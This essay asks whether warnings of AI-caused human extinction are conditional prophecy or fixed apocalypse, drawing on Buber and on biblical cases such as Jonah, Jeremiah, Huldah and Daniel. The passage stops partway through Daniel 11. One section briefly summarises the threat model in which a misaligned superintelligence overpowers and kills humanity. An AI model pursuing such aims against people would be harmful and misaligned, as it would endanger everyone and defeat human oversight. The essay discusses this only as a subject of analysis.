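# AI extinction warnings: conditional prophecy or fixed apocalypse?

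## Two ways of announcing a disaster

A warning of disaster can be conditional ("stop or the city falls") or fixed ("the city will fall"). People who hear the conditional warning can act on it to try to save the city. If the warning is fixed, they can pack, pray or try to understand why, but on the face of it they cannot prevent the disaster. Biblical scholars call this the difference between prophecy and apocalyptic. It also applies to recent public warnings that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. Some people who give these warnings ask for a change of course, while others sound as though the outcome is settled.

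Whether a warning is fixed or conditional determines how to judge the speaker afterwards. A man who announces that a city will be destroyed on a certain day is wrong if it survives that day. But if he warned the people to stop what they were doing, and they stopped, the city's survival may be what he wanted.

A *prophetic warning* is an announcement of a disaster that the hearers can avert by changing their conduct, whether or not the speaker states that condition. A *deterministic apocalypse* is an announcement that the end is already fixed, so hearers can prepare for it or understand it but not prevent it. Neither requires a god, since a physician or an engineer can issue a prophetic warning, and an astronomer who has calculated the path of an unstoppable comet could announce a deterministic apocalypse.

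### Buber's contrast

In *Prophecy, Apocalyptic, and the Historical Hour* (1957), the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber formulated the distinction in a way that political theorists still argue over. He published the German original in 1954, after decades of translating and interpreting the Hebrew Bible.

Buber's prophet speaks to people who can still choose. God made human beings with "the power of actually choosing between the ways", in the English wording that Millen quotes in *Martin Buber as Interpreter of the Bible* (1984). The German text, now in Buber's *Schriften zum Messianismus*, expresses the same idea by calling the human being a "centre of surprise" in creation. For the apocalyptic writer, there are no surprises left because everything has already been decided, and human choices are a sham. Nothing people do brings about the future, because it has always existed in heaven. Buber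 adds that in mature apocalyptic there is no longer a historical future, because the end of all history is near.

Buber treats two separate claims as one, that the future is fixed and that history is about to end. Someone can hold the second without the first by believing that history is about to end unless people act. A warning of human extinction always concerns the end of history, so we can't tell from its subject alone which of Buber's two kinds it belongs to.

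The idea predates the essay. Maurice Friedman, Buber's translator and interpreter, finds it in the biblical studies of the 1940s and early 1950s in *The Faith of the Bible*. On Friedman's account, the prophets made predictions so that people in the present might turn back to God, and they refused to treat the future as already fixed. Their message therefore changed with the situation. Jeremiah's hearers felt safe, so he attacked their trust in a God who would guard them whatever they did. The unnamed prophet known as Second Isaiah spoke to people in deep adversity and argued against the belief in a God who only punishes. Such a change would make a forecaster look unreliable, but it makes sense for someone trying to move an audience, because the two audiences were making opposite mistakes.

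False prophets tell people what they want to hear, and Friedman describes their god as one who is ready to help unconditionally. An unconditional promise of safety therefore fails Buber's test as badly as an unconditional prophecy of doom, because in both cases the outcome doesn't depend on what the hearers do.

Buber did not object to hoping for a perfect age. Samuel Hayim Brody, who edited Buber's writings on messianism, points out that the prophets expected one too. But they did not use a revealed plan to predict the steps leading to it. They called for *teshuva*, Hebrew for "turning" or "return", and they could do so only because they thought people could turn there and then.

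### What Buber was arguing against

Buber's modern target was Marxism. In *Paths in Utopia*, his postwar book on socialism, he divided all socialist movements into prophetic and apocalyptic ones. As Wycoff explains in *Between Prophecy and Apocalypse* (2021), the prophetic movements were those of the utopian socialists, who founded voluntary communities and left the renewal of society to human agency. The apocalyptic ones were those of the Marxists, who believed that great historical tendencies reveal themselves to preordained revolutionaries at the decisive moment. Buber placed his own hope in the kibbutzim, the cooperative settlements of Jewish Palestine and then Israel, and concluded that socialists had to choose between Moscow and Jerusalem.

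He was not alone in seeing an old religious pattern in communism. *Apocalypse without Kingdom*, an essay published by e-flux, describes the revolutionaries as secular heirs to apocalyptic thought, for whom the revolution was the apocalypse and a "kingdom" would follow it. The title refers to a bleaker possibility, an end with nothing after it, as human extinction would be.

Buber's suspicion of such politics went back to the Bavarian revolution of 1918 and 1919, which several of his friends had joined. Mendes-Flohr, in *The Kingdom of God. Martin Buber's Critique of Messianic Politics* (2008), quotes a letter that Buber wrote on 22 February 1919, just after he returned from Munich and a day after an assassin killed the revolution's leader, Kurt Eisner. Buber wrote that he had sat up at night with the revolutionaries in hours of "apocalyptic gravity" and had sometimes felt among them like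 a Cassandra, the seer of Greek myth whose true predictions nobody believed. Ten weeks later counter-revolutionary troops beat his closest friend, Gustav Landauer, to death. By 1930 Buber was arguing that no politics could legitimately call itself messianic. People had to work for the kingdom of God in every sphere of ordinary life, he argued, and nobody could say which piece of the work would lead to the goal.

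He also spent more than twenty years on a novel about the temptation, *Gog and Magog*, which came out in Hebrew in 1944. Its Hasidic rabbis try by prayer and mystical practice to turn Napoleon's wars into the last battle before the redemption. They believe the end is scripted and still work hard to bring it about, as Marx's followers did. A deterministic announcement can therefore make people work furiously. It is deterministic because, according to the speaker, their work only carries out the script or speeds it up.

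### The objection that Buber ranks what he describes

Buber ranks prophecy above apocalypse, associating prophecy with freedom and dialogue and apocalypse with a sham fight. Wycoff shows where this ranking comes from in the socialist case. Friedrich Engels had already divided socialism into utopian and scientific kinds and preferred the scientific. Buber kept the division, gave it theological names and reversed the preference. Even Brody, who is fond of Buber, remarks when introducing him that Buber had no qualms about using critical biblical scholarship to serve the theological politics he favoured.

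If "apocalyptic" already means "worse", a critic who applies the word to an AI warning condemns it without examining the reasons for it. A deterministic announcement may also be true, and the astronomer does nothing wrong by reporting the comet's orbit.

Buber ranks prophecy above apocalypse because he believes that God made people free. On this view the future really is open, and anyone who calls it closed is mistaken as well as disheartening. A reader who shares the belief has grounds for the ranking. But the ranking then depends on a claim about what people can change, and in the case of AI that is a question of engineering and politics, which a study of literary genres can't answer. It is therefore sensible to use Buber's distinction to describe warnings without adopting his judgment of them.

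Other critics doubt that prophecy and apocalypse are as distinct as Buber claimed. Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism and a friend and frequent opponent of Buber, thought the apocalyptic vision too deeply rooted in the human mind for anyone to remove it from messianic hope. Mendes-Flohr describes their disagreement. Wycoff finds that Buber's own scheme implies that history moves towards a goal, which is hard to reconcile with his praise of the open future. Walter Benjamin, whose letters are Wycoff's starting point, disliked the nationalism in Buber's politics more than anything in his theory of prophecy.

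Millen makes a different complaint, which may be the most useful one for the study of warnings. Buber's prophet comes away from meeting God with a sense of presence and direction, but with hardly any instructions. She argues that prescriptive content is just as essential in the Jewish tradition. A secular warning can also lack instructions, and telling people to "turn back" is of little use if they don't know what that would involve.

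### What an AI extinction warning claims

The usual argument starts from *superintelligence*, meaning an AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Companies are trying to build ever more capable systems, and people who give the warning expect this to produce a superintelligence, perhaps soon. They also say that nobody has a reliable solution to *alignment*, the problem of making an AI's aims and behaviour match what people intend. A superintelligence with the wrong aims might kill everyone, even without hating anyone, because people would be in its way or using resources it could use. They could no more outmanoeuvre it than a novice can beat a chess program. It is open to dispute whether such a system is near, whether alignment will prove so hard, and whether a system with bad aims could overpower people.

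People who discuss the danger often give a number for it, known as *P(doom)*: a speaker's personal probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The number looks as if it should show which kind of announcement the speaker is making. It does not, and some invented figures show why. Suppose a speaker thinks catastrophe 95 per cent likely if development goes on and 5 per cent likely if governments halt it, and gives a halt one chance in ten. Her P(doom) is then

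0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

A second speaker might think catastrophe 86 per cent likely whatever governments do. He and the first speaker would both tell an interviewer "86 per cent", but she believes a halt would cut the risk by ninety percentage points, while he believes it would make no difference. His view is *fatalism*, the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome. She is pessimistic only about whether people will bring about a halt. A single figure for P(doom) doesn't show how far a speaker thinks human action could change the risk.

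### Wording and purpose

A warning can be conditional even if its wording is not. When a mother calls "you'll fall!" to a child on a wall, her sentence has no "if", but nobody says she was wrong when the child climbs down. Jonah's oracle to Nineveh, the short message he delivers as the word of God, has no "if" either.

Buber included this in his account of prophecy. Friedman reports that, for Buber, even a prophet's announcement of unconditional disaster "contained a hidden alternative". The prophet declares that the end is certain, and the people's despair affects them more deeply than a milder threat would have. It leads them to turn to God, and this turning saves them. On this view, the warning works partly because it leaves out the "unless", since people who hear an escape clause may start to bargain over it.

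People may not actually behave this way, and despair might just as easily make them give up. Buber's account also has a logical weakness. If readers are allowed to find hidden alternatives, they can find one in any text. They could read an implied "unless" into Daniel and 4 Ezra, ancient Jewish works that scholars class as apocalyptic, and these would then count as prophetic warnings. The distinction between prophecy and apocalypse would no longer separate any texts.

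Wording can mislead in the other direction too. "The city falls unless the river runs uphill" is phrased as a conditional, but its condition is impossible to meet. Many other cases are harder to classify. If a speaker says that humanity will die unless every government on Earth agrees to stop, the speaker may mean it as a warning or as something close to a fixed prophecy, and how hearers take it depends on whether they think such an agreement is feasible.

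### Four questions to ask of a warning

A reader has to look at what else the speaker says and does to find the purpose behind the wording. Four questions cover most of this evidence, and they apply equally well to an ancient oracle, a sermon or an open letter about AI. The answers may not all suggest the same purpose.

1. *Does the speaker present the outcome as fixed?* A high probability is not enough for a yes, as the arithmetic of P(doom) shows. The evidence to look for is whether the speaker's estimate would move if people behaved differently.

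2. *Whose conduct could change it?* The answer might be a king, a whole people, a few companies or the governments of two or three countries. A speaker who can name no one has come close to announcing a fixed end, however many times the word "unless" appears. Millen's complaint belongs here as well: it helps to know which conduct, and not only whose.

3. *Is the speaker addressing those people?* Telling a king that his injustice will ruin the city is a different act from telling the king's victims, in private, that his ruin is certain. The address can be indirect. Someone who warns voters about AI may be trying to reach legislators through them, and that counts, provided the voters have some way of passing the pressure on.

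4. *Would the speaker count a failed prediction as success?* Cassandra is vindicated when Troy burns. A speaker with a prophet's purpose would rather look foolish in a city that is still standing. The test is a hard one to apply from outside, since a city that repented in time and a city that was never in danger look the same the morning after.

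## What the Hebrew prophets' texts show

The Book of Jonah tells the best-known story of a prophet whose warning saves the people he threatens. God orders Jonah to proclaim judgment on Nineveh, an Assyrian city, for its wickedness. Jonah boards a ship to escape the task and goes to Nineveh only after a storm, three days inside a fish and a second order. He walks one day's distance into the city and calls out, "Forty days more, and Nineveh shall be overthrown!" (Jewish Publication Society translation, 1985, in COJS's *Jonah 1-4*).

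Jonah's oracle to Nineveh is five words long in Hebrew (*od arba'im yom ve-Nineveh nehpakhet*) and states no condition. Jonah doesn't say what the city has done wrong or what it could do about it. The biblical scholar Yair Zakovitch, in a comment included in the class notes in Sefaria's *Megillot III ix Jonah 3 Jonah Prophesies to Nineveh*, calls the proclamation cursory. Jonah has crossed only a third of the city, and he leaves out the usual opening, "Thus said the Lord".

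The last word of Jonah's five-word prophecy comes from a verb meaning to turn over. Biblical writers use it for the end of Sodom, so a hearer would take it to mean destruction. But they also use it for a change of character, as when Samuel tells Saul that he will turn into another man. The rabbis of the Babylonian Talmud held that Jonah did not know whether the overturning would be for good or ill. According to the explanation that Sefaria prints, the prophecy came true when the Ninevites turned their lives around, and God never revoked it.

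The writer may well have intended the pun, but the difficulty remains because the same chapter ends with God renouncing a punishment he had planned. Jonah is furious about this, and he would have had less reason to complain if he thought his oracle had just come true.

### The king's guess and the prophet's anger

The people of Nineveh believe the oracle at once and begin to fast. The story gives no reason for their trust, but a medieval commentator wrote that the sailors from Jonah's ship were in the city and vouched for him. When the news reaches the king, he puts on sackcloth, sits in ashes and orders a fast for people and animals. He also tells everyone to turn back from evil and injustice, asking, "Who knows but that God may turn and relent?"

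The king has supplied the condition and the instructions that Jonah left out, and Zakovitch says that he takes over the role of the prophet. But he has no promise that the city will be spared. The evangelical theologian Talbert (2026), in *A Royal Fellowship of Death*, asks why God would have given Nineveh forty days, or any warning at all, if he meant only to destroy it, and suggests that the Ninevites wondered about this too. The warning doesn't prove that they can be spared, since a court also tells a condemned man the date of his execution. But the king has reason to act without proof. If the sentence is final, his people will only have gone hungry for some days, and if it isn't, a change of conduct may save their lives.

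God sees that the people of Nineveh are turning back from their evil ways and does not carry out the punishment. Jonah then says he fled because he knew that God is compassionate and would relent. He asks to die. In *Testing Prophecy*, the former British chief rabbi Jonathan Sacks suggests that Jonah may be upset because wicked people have escaped what they deserved, or because he has been made to look a fool. An early medieval retelling, *Pirqe de Rabbi Eliezer*, favours the second explanation. In its version, quoted by the biblical scholar Lena-Sofia Tiemeyer in *Peace for Our Time* (2017), God had already sent Jonah to threaten Jerusalem, Jerusalem had repented, and the Israelites had called him a false prophet. He did not want the other nations to call him one too.

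God answers by making a plant grow up to shade Jonah, then sending a worm to kill it, and Jonah grieves for the plant. God says that Jonah cares about a plant that he did not grow and that lasted a single day, and asks, should God not care about a city of more than 120,000 people, and many animals? The book ends with that question unanswered.

God and Jonah want different things from the oracle. God would count a failed prediction as a success, while Jonah waits outside the city to see what will happen to it and is miserable when it survives. Someone who judged the warning by its messenger would wrongly conclude that the city's destruction was fixed. This complicates the test of asking what a speaker hopes for, because a warning can pass through several people with different hopes.

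The book of Jonah is a story that most scholars date long after the events it describes. It is good evidence of how its writer thought about threats, but it is not evidence that a real city ever reformed itself in this way.

### Jeremiah's rule

Jonah feared that God would relent, and in Jeremiah 18 God states this as a general rule. Jeremiah prophesied in Jerusalem in the decades before the Babylonians destroyed the city in 586 BCE. In Posen Library's *The Parable of the Potter*, Jeremiah watches a potter whose vessel has spoiled make the same clay into another one. God then says that if he decrees a kingdom's destruction and it turns back from its wickedness, he changes his mind. He does the same if he decrees that a kingdom will flourish and it then disobeys him.

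Talbert compares this passage with Jonah 3 and finds the same Hebrew words in both for speaking, turning, evil, relenting and destroying. He treats Nineveh as the classic example of the rule. Given the shared wording, probably either one writer knew the other's work or both drew on a common way of talking about such threats.

The rule in Jeremiah 18 helps with a weakness in Buber's idea of a hidden alternative, which is that readers could find one in any text they liked. There, God declares in advance how people should understand his threats against nations, so the reader doesn't have to invent the "unless". But the declaration appears in one book, and we can't conclude from it that every prophet, or every editor of a prophet's words, accepted the rule.

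God then applies the rule to Judah, Jerusalem's kingdom. He is planning a disaster and tells its people to turn back, but he expects them to answer, "It is no use", and keep following their own plans. This apparent fatalism is the hearers' excuse for doing what they already wanted to do. Jeremiah's message has told them that turning back could prevent the disaster.

### The trial of Jeremiah

In Jeremiah 26, an argument about an unfulfilled threat helps to save the prophet's life. At the beginning of King Jehoiakim's reign, around 609 BCE, God tells Jeremiah to speak in the temple court to people from all over Judah. "Perhaps they will listen", God says in Posen Library's *Jeremiah's Trial and Rescue*. Jeremiah must tell them that if they do not obey, God will make the temple like Shiloh, an earlier sanctuary that lay in ruins.

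The priests, the prophets and the crowd seize Jeremiah and demand his death. They repeat his warning that the temple will become like Shiloh and the city will lie desolate, but they leave out the condition. In his defence, Jeremiah restores it by telling them to mend their ways so that God may renounce the punishment.

Some elders then cite the precedent of the prophet Micah, who about a century earlier had announced, with no condition attached, that Zion would become a ploughed field and Jerusalem a heap of ruins. King Hezekiah did not kill Micah. He feared God and pleaded with God, who relented. Talbert writes that Micah's warning "did not fail but succeeded". The elders treat the unfulfilled prophecy as a reason to respect prophets like Jeremiah.

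This is the clearest case in the Hebrew Bible of people looking back at a threat that did not come true and judging it a success. It is weaker evidence that the threat had the effect they claimed. The Book of Micah records the oracle but doesn't mention Hezekiah's response. The elders know that Micah spoke, the king prayed and the city survived, and they infer that the prayer saved it. A sceptic in the crowd could have said that Jerusalem had never been in danger.

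The argument also did not protect everyone who could have used it. Another prophet, Uriah, said the same things as Jeremiah and fled to Egypt when he heard that King Jehoiakim wanted him dead. Jehoiakim had him brought back and killed. Jeremiah had a powerful protector, Ahikam son of Shaphan, whom the chapter credits with keeping him out of the hands of the people. The king of Nineveh had repented after a warning of five words in Hebrew, but ten chapters after Uriah's death, Jehoiakim listens to a scroll of Jeremiah's warnings, cuts it up as a courtier reads it, and burns it piece by piece.

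### Which failures discredit a prophet

The elders' argument conflicts with the law in Deuteronomy 18:21–22. There Moses tells the Israelites that if what a prophet proclaims does not come true, God did not send the message. The prophet has spoken presumptuously, and they need not fear him. By this test, Jonah and Micah were both false prophets. The test is also of little use to people who must act before a deadline, because they cannot apply it until the deadline has passed.

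The usual solution comes from a public quarrel in Jeremiah 28. Babylon had already deported a king of Judah and part of the kingdom's upper class, and Jeremiah wore a yoke on his neck to show that Judah should submit. A rival prophet, Hananiah, announced that God would break Babylon's power and that the exiles and the stolen temple vessels would return within two years. In Posen Library's *A Contest between True and False Prophets*, Jeremiah first answered "Amen!", because he would be glad to be wrong. But he added that earlier prophets had foretold war and disaster against many lands, and that when a prophet foretells good fortune, people can know that God sent him only when his word comes true. Hananiah then took the yoke from Jeremiah's neck and broke it.

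Later Jewish readers found an asymmetry in this reply. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Yirmeyahu and Chananya Son of Azur (chapter 28)* explains that the rabbis of the Jerusalem Talmud imagined Hananiah asking Jeremiah for a sign. Jeremiah refuses because he has prophesied evil, and God sometimes announces evil and then relents. Hananiah must produce a sign because he prophesies good. In AlHaTorah's *Yirmeyahu's Confrontation With Chananyah*, the medieval commentator Rashi has Jeremiah put it more bluntly: if the retribution does not come, "I am not a liar".

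The twelfth-century philosopher and jurist Maimonides set out a legal test for prophets in chapter 10 of *Foundations of the Torah*, part of his code of Jewish law. An English version appears in Fordham University's *Rambam Yesodei Hatorah* (Rambam is his Hebrew acronym). If a prophet predicts a death, a famine or a war and it does not happen, nobody may call him false for it. God is merciful, and the people may have repented, as the Ninevites did. God may also have postponed the sentence, as he did for Hezekiah, who fell ill and heard from the prophet Isaiah that he would die, but prayed and received fifteen more years. If a prophet promises something good and it does not happen, however, he is certainly false, so people can test a prophet only by his favourable predictions.

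Jeremiah 18 describes God taking back a promise, so Maimonides had to explain his claim that God never does. The notes to *Yesodei haTorah Chapter 10* give his answer, from another of his works, that God may withdraw a promise he made to someone privately but not one that a prophet has proclaimed in public. Otherwise people would have no way of testing prophets, and any impostor could blame a failed promise on his hearers' sins. This would make the rule useful, but it doesn't show that the biblical writers followed it. In a case Talbert cites, a man of God tells the priest Eli that God had indeed promised his family a lasting priesthood, "but now" will cut it off.

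Sacks admits that the asymmetry creates a serious problem, because it makes a prophecy of disaster impossible to refute. Anyone can threaten a city and claim the credit when it survives, and warnings about AI face the same difficulty. Maimonides limits the problem by requiring a new prophet to prove himself through ordinary predictions. He must make many of them and get every detail right, since astrologers and diviners are also right some of the time. On this view, an unfulfilled threat can't earn a prophet people's trust, though it doesn't count against one who already has it.

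Sacks goes further and concludes that a prophet speaks to avert catastrophe and that "If a prophecy comes true it has failed." This describes the purpose of Micah's oracle well, at least as the elders understood it, but it explains less well how prophets gained their authority. Jeremiah's own warnings came true, and later generations revered him for it.

A legend about Hananiah also fits poorly with the asymmetry. After Hananiah broke the yoke, Jeremiah told him that he would die within the year. The notes to *Yesodei haTorah Chapter 10* retell a story from the Jerusalem Talmud in which Hananiah dies on the last day of the year, having ordered his sons to hide his death for a day so that Jeremiah would look like a false prophet. Under Maimonides' rule, the trick would have been pointless, because a failed threat of death would have proved nothing against Jeremiah.

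In *The Fallacy of 'True and False' in Prophecy Illustrated by Jer 28:8-9* (2012), the biblical scholar Matthijs de Jong argues that Jeremiah's reply to Hananiah contains no such asymmetry. He says everyone has forgotten to ask for whom the prophets foretold war or peace. The old prophets foretold war against "mighty countries and great kingdoms", meaning foreign powers. Hananiah follows them, since he predicts the downfall of Babylon. Jeremiah is the exception, because he predicts that Babylon will prosper and tells Judah to survive by submitting to it. De Jong also translates the decisive clause as "when his word comes true", not "only if". On this reading, the verses would claim that the man with the unwelcome message had turned out to be right. They would not give a rule for exposing optimists, and they would have nothing to do with the test in Deuteronomy.

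De Jong's reading accounts for the foreign kingdoms, which scholars who hold the usual reading have to explain away. He acknowledges that his reading goes against a full scholarly consensus. If he is right, chapter 28 no longer supports the asymmetry, though it is the most famous proof text for it. The asymmetry's claim about threats doesn't depend on that chapter, because the elders who defended Jeremiah with Micah's example had already reasoned about threats in that way.

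### Sentences without appeal

Other prophets announce a disaster that repentance cannot prevent. In 2 Kings 22, the high priest Hilkiah finds a book of the law in the temple. King Josiah hears it read, tears his clothes and sends officials to ask the prophet Huldah what God intends. She answers that God will bring disaster on Jerusalem and that nobody will quench his anger. Because Josiah has humbled himself and wept, she says, he will go to his grave in peace and will not see the disaster.

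In Huldah's prophecy, repentance can only delay the disaster. Josiah then carries out the most thorough religious reform in the history of the monarchy. The narrator says that no king before or after him turned to God so completely, but adds in the next verse that God still did not turn from his anger, because of what Josiah's grandfather Manasseh had done. This plainly contradicts Jeremiah 18, where God says he will relent if a nation he has threatened turns from evil. The story also shows Josiah working hard at reform even though he believed the judgment was final.

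Huldah promised Josiah that he would go to his grave in peace, but an Egyptian pharaoh killed him at Megiddo in 609 BCE. Defenders of Huldah reply that she meant only that he would die before Jerusalem fell. A strict reader of Maimonides would need some such reply, because otherwise a true prophet made a public promise that failed.

Isaiah's commission in Isaiah 6 is harsher still. God tells him to dull the people's minds and stop their ears, so that they will not understand, turn back and be healed. Isaiah asks how long this must go on, and God answers that it will last until the cities lie empty. Many readers take the passage as a bitter look back at years of unheeded preaching, and elsewhere in the book God tells the people that they will prosper if they obey and die by the sword if they refuse. Even so, the commission in this chapter includes no such condition, and its stated purpose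 is to keep the people from turning back.

In Amos 8, God shows the prophet a basket of summer fruit (*qayits*) and, with a pun, declares that the end (*qets*) has come for Israel and that he will not pardon them again. He had relented twice in the previous chapter, when Amos saw locusts and then fire coming and begged him to stop. After that, Amos stops asking. The series suggests that a threat people can avert may later become fixed. Talbert agrees that a conditional prophecy may become an unconditional one. Similarly, in Jeremiah 7, just after a version of the prophet's temple sermon, God forbids him to pray for the people.

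A warning about the same danger can therefore be prophetic in one year and deterministic in another, because the time left to act, or God's patience, has changed.

### Did the prophets announce doom or call for repentance?

Scholars disagree about which of these messages was the prophets' own. Some take the announcements of doom at face value. The historian Elias Bickerman, whom Sefaria's notes quote, insisted that Jonah was the herald of God's wrath and declared a fixed fate, rather than a missionary threatening a punishment that people could escape. Bickerman borrowed the Latin terms *fata denunciativa*, for a fate that is announced, and *fata conditionalia*, for one that depends on conduct. He could cite Augustine, who wrote that Jonah had announced God's coming anger and not his mercy.

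That is a fair account of what Jonah said, but it doesn't explain why God sent him to say it. God's behaviour in the rest of the story makes more sense if the oracle was revocable from the start.

Scholars on the other side think that prophets usually threatened judgment in order to prevent it. Talbert quotes Robert Chisholm's view that a prediction of judgment is often, if not usually, a conditional statement of God's intentions, meant to prompt a response that will keep it from coming true. Bentall (2017), in *Jeremiah's Temple Sermon and the Hermeneutics of Tradition*, defends a similar reading of the two accounts of the temple sermon, in Jeremiah 7 and 26. Chapter 7 is harder for him to read this way, since it moves from a promise through a warning to what sounds like an unconditional sentence on the temple. Bentall holds that the sermon as a whole still aims at repentance and that chapter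 26 supports this. He is reading the finished texts as Christian scripture, so his conclusion concerns what they communicate and not necessarily what Jeremiah originally said.

De Jong argues that prophets in the ancient Near East worked for the good of king and country. Eighteenth-century BCE letters from the Syrian city of Mari and archives from Assyria contain oracles that encourage kings, criticise them and sometimes back their rivals. Officials checked oracles or reported them so that the king could respond. If a prophet announced a disaster and people averted it, nobody called him false, because he had done his job. De Jong thinks the historical prophets of Israel and Judah worked in the same way. The picture of lonely men predicting an irrevocable end came later, from scribes who knew that Assyria had destroyed the northern kingdom and Babylon had destroyed Jerusalem, and who wanted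 to explain both as punishment for sin.

On this theory, the prophecies of unavoidable doom were mostly written after the disaster. Such a prophecy is no use to people who could still escape, but survivors could take it as a sign that their god had not been beaten. Huldah's oracle fits this theory well, because people needed an explanation for why a king as good as Josiah had failed to save his country.

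The theory depends on sorting each book into older and younger layers, which risks circular reasoning. A scholar who assumes that real prophets issued avertable warnings will be inclined to date every irrevocable one late. De Jong has independent reasons for separating layers in Jeremiah 28, where the prophet's mild first answer to Hananiah clashes with his later curse. He also notes that the common view is still that Jeremiah himself announced an irrevocable judgment on Judah. Scholars disagree about who wrote what and when, but nobody disputes that the finished Hebrew Bible contains both kinds of announcement, sometimes under the same prophet's name.

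### The watchman

Ezekiel prophesied among the exiles in Babylonia, before and after Jerusalem fell. In chapter 33 God compares him to a town's watchman, who must blow his horn when he sees an enemy coming. If someone hears the horn and ignores it, that person is responsible for his own death. If the watchman keeps silent and people die, God holds him to account.

The watchman's duty doesn't depend on whether anyone will listen. Sefaria's notes quote God telling Ezekiel, at his first calling, that foreign peoples would listen to him but the house of Israel will refuse. God sends him to Israel anyway. Nineveh, in Jonah's story, is one such foreign people. A watchman who expects his hearers to ignore him is predicting their response, not declaring that they cannot escape.

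Unlike the defiant people in Jeremiah 18, Ezekiel's hearers then object that their sins weigh on them and they are wasting away, and they ask how they can live. Ezekiel must answer that God takes no pleasure in the death of the wicked and wants them to turn from their ways and live. He repeats "Turn back" and asks why they should die. God adds that even when he has told a wicked man "you shall die", the man will live if he gives up his crimes and restores what he has stolen.

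This applies Jeremiah's rule to individuals, and it covers a statement with no "if" in it. The passage also counts against Buber's suggestion that a prophet's announcement of certain doom works by driving people to despair. Ezekiel's listeners have already despaired, and their despair keeps them from acting. He treats it as a mistake he has to correct before his warning can be useful.

A few verses later, a fugitive arrives with news that Jerusalem has fallen. The warning has failed to save the city, but the call to turn still applies to the survivors. The chapter that best explains a warner's duty to prevent harm also promises that the harm will vindicate him. At its end, God says that crowds come to hear Ezekiel as they would a singer with a pleasant voice but do nothing he tells them, and that when the disaster comes, they will know a prophet has been among them.

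### Nineveh's other ending

The Babylonians and the Medes sacked the real Nineveh in 612 BCE, and it never recovered. Tiemeyer argues that this changes the meaning of Jonah, because the book's first readers already knew the city had fallen.

She thinks the writer wanted readers to recognise the prophet's name from 2 Kings 14, where a Jonah son of Amittai appears under King Jeroboam II of Israel, who reigned in the first half of the eighth century BCE. They would then place the story before Assyria's worst attacks. In 721 the Assyrian king Sargon II destroyed the northern kingdom of Israel, Jonah's country. In 701 Sennacherib devastated Judah and came close to taking Jerusalem. Later Nineveh fell. For readers living after these events, the reprieve in chapter 3 had let Nineveh survive long enough to ruin their ancestors.

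Tiemeyer compares the effect to a television series about Anne Boleyn that stops at her wedding to Henry VIII. The audience knows she was later beheaded, and the writers know the audience knows. The scholar Ehud Ben Zvi had already written of a "double ending", in which Nineveh is saved in the story but was destroyed in history. He reads the book as satire that partly mocks readers who credit repentance with too much power over God, and partly those who worry too much about exact deadlines. Tiemeyer thinks it is more serious, closer to a philosophical argument about whether God's mercy to Nineveh was just.

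She builds on Isaac Abravanel, a fifteenth-century Jewish commentator. Abravanel suggested that Jonah foresaw what Assyria would do to Israel and fled so that Nineveh would go unwarned and perish. Jonah expected to drown for fleeing and accepted this to save Israel. On this reading, he refuses to warn Nineveh because he fears the warning will work, not because he fears it will fail and embarrass him.

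Abravanel's reading depends on assumptions that the story doesn't supply, as Tiemeyer points out. God might have found another nation to punish Israel, and a truly reformed Assyria might have left Israel alone. The book never mentions Israel's destruction or the Assyrian empire, and most readers have found in it a simple lesson about mercy. We can be fairly sure that early readers knew that Nineveh was later destroyed, but it is harder to show that the writer meant this knowledge to count against the reprieve. Some ancient readers were certainly uneasy about the reprieve. One version of the Book of Tobit has Jonah foretelling Nineveh's fall and omits the repentance, and the historian Josephus also omits the repentance.

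Another common solution is that the Ninevites' repentance did not last. This would fit Jeremiah's rule, under which God can take back a threat, and can also take back a reprieve if a nation returns to its old ways. Jonah's warning would then have delayed Nineveh's destruction by more than a century, as Hezekiah's prayer delayed Jerusalem's in the elders' account. But during that time Nineveh's armies destroyed Israel. Tiemeyer asks whether the mission was worth it for the sake of the men, women and children alive in the city when Jonah arrived, and she thinks the book leaves readers free to side with Jonah.

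## What the apocalyptic texts show

Huldah told King Josiah that repentance could no longer save Jerusalem, but she blamed the disaster on the people's worship of other gods, so they could once have prevented it. In the books of Daniel and 4 Ezra, angels describe a timetable that people could never change. Both writers lived through national catastrophes and wrote under the name of a wise man from centuries earlier, who appears to foresee the writer's own time.

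### Seventy years become 490

Jeremiah had prophesied that Babylon would dominate Judah for seventy years. In *Daniel, Chapter 9*, from the annotated Bible of the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops, the exile Daniel studies this number. He puts on sackcloth and ashes, as the king of Nineveh did, confesses his people's sins, and says that disaster came because they did not turn back from their wickedness. This is Jeremiah's rule, and someone who knew it might expect God to relent now that Daniel has repented on the nation's behalf.

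But the angel Gabriel interrupts the prayer with an answer that God gave as soon as Daniel began to speak. "Seventy weeks are decreed", he says, for the people and their city. Each week is seven years, so the total is 490 years. Gabriel divides the weeks into groups of 7, 62 and 1, or 49, 434 and 7 years. The bishops' annotators date the start of the last week to the murder of the high priest Onias III in 171 BCE. Halfway through that week, in 167, the Seleucid king Antiochus IV desecrated the Temple in Jerusalem.

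Gabriel sets no condition. He uses "decreed" again for the war and for the ruin of the "desolator", so the persecutor's fall is as certain as the persecution. Daniel's prayer brings him an explanation but doesn't change the schedule. The decree does include what he asked for: at the end of the seventy weeks, sin will stop and God will forgive the people's guilt.

Human conduct may have helped set the number. Daniel's prayer mentions the curses in the law of Moses, and one of these, in Leviticus 26, threatens sevenfold punishment for people who keep disobeying. The writer may have multiplied Jeremiah's seventy years by seven for that reason. Even so, Gabriel doesn't suggest that people can still shorten the punishment.

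The figures don't match the historical dates. Cyrus of Persia captured Babylon in 539 BCE, 368 years before Onias died, but Gabriel gives the interval as 434 years. The annotators therefore treat the numbers as rough proportions. A reader in the 160s BCE could still work out that he was living in the last week of the prophecy.

### Past events in the future tense

In Daniel 11 another angel tells Daniel about a long series of wars between a "king of the south" and a "king of the north". Livius' *Daniel 11 in Context*, a commentary on an ancient history website, matches the verses one by one to the wars between the Ptolemies of Egypt and the Seleucids of Syria, who divided much of Alexander the Great's empire. The angel describes a marriage alliance that ends badly, the Egyptian victory at Raphia in 217 BCE and the Roman defeat of Antiochus III at Magnesia in 190. He then describes Antiochus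 IV at much greater length, including how Roman ships forced him out of Egypt in 168.

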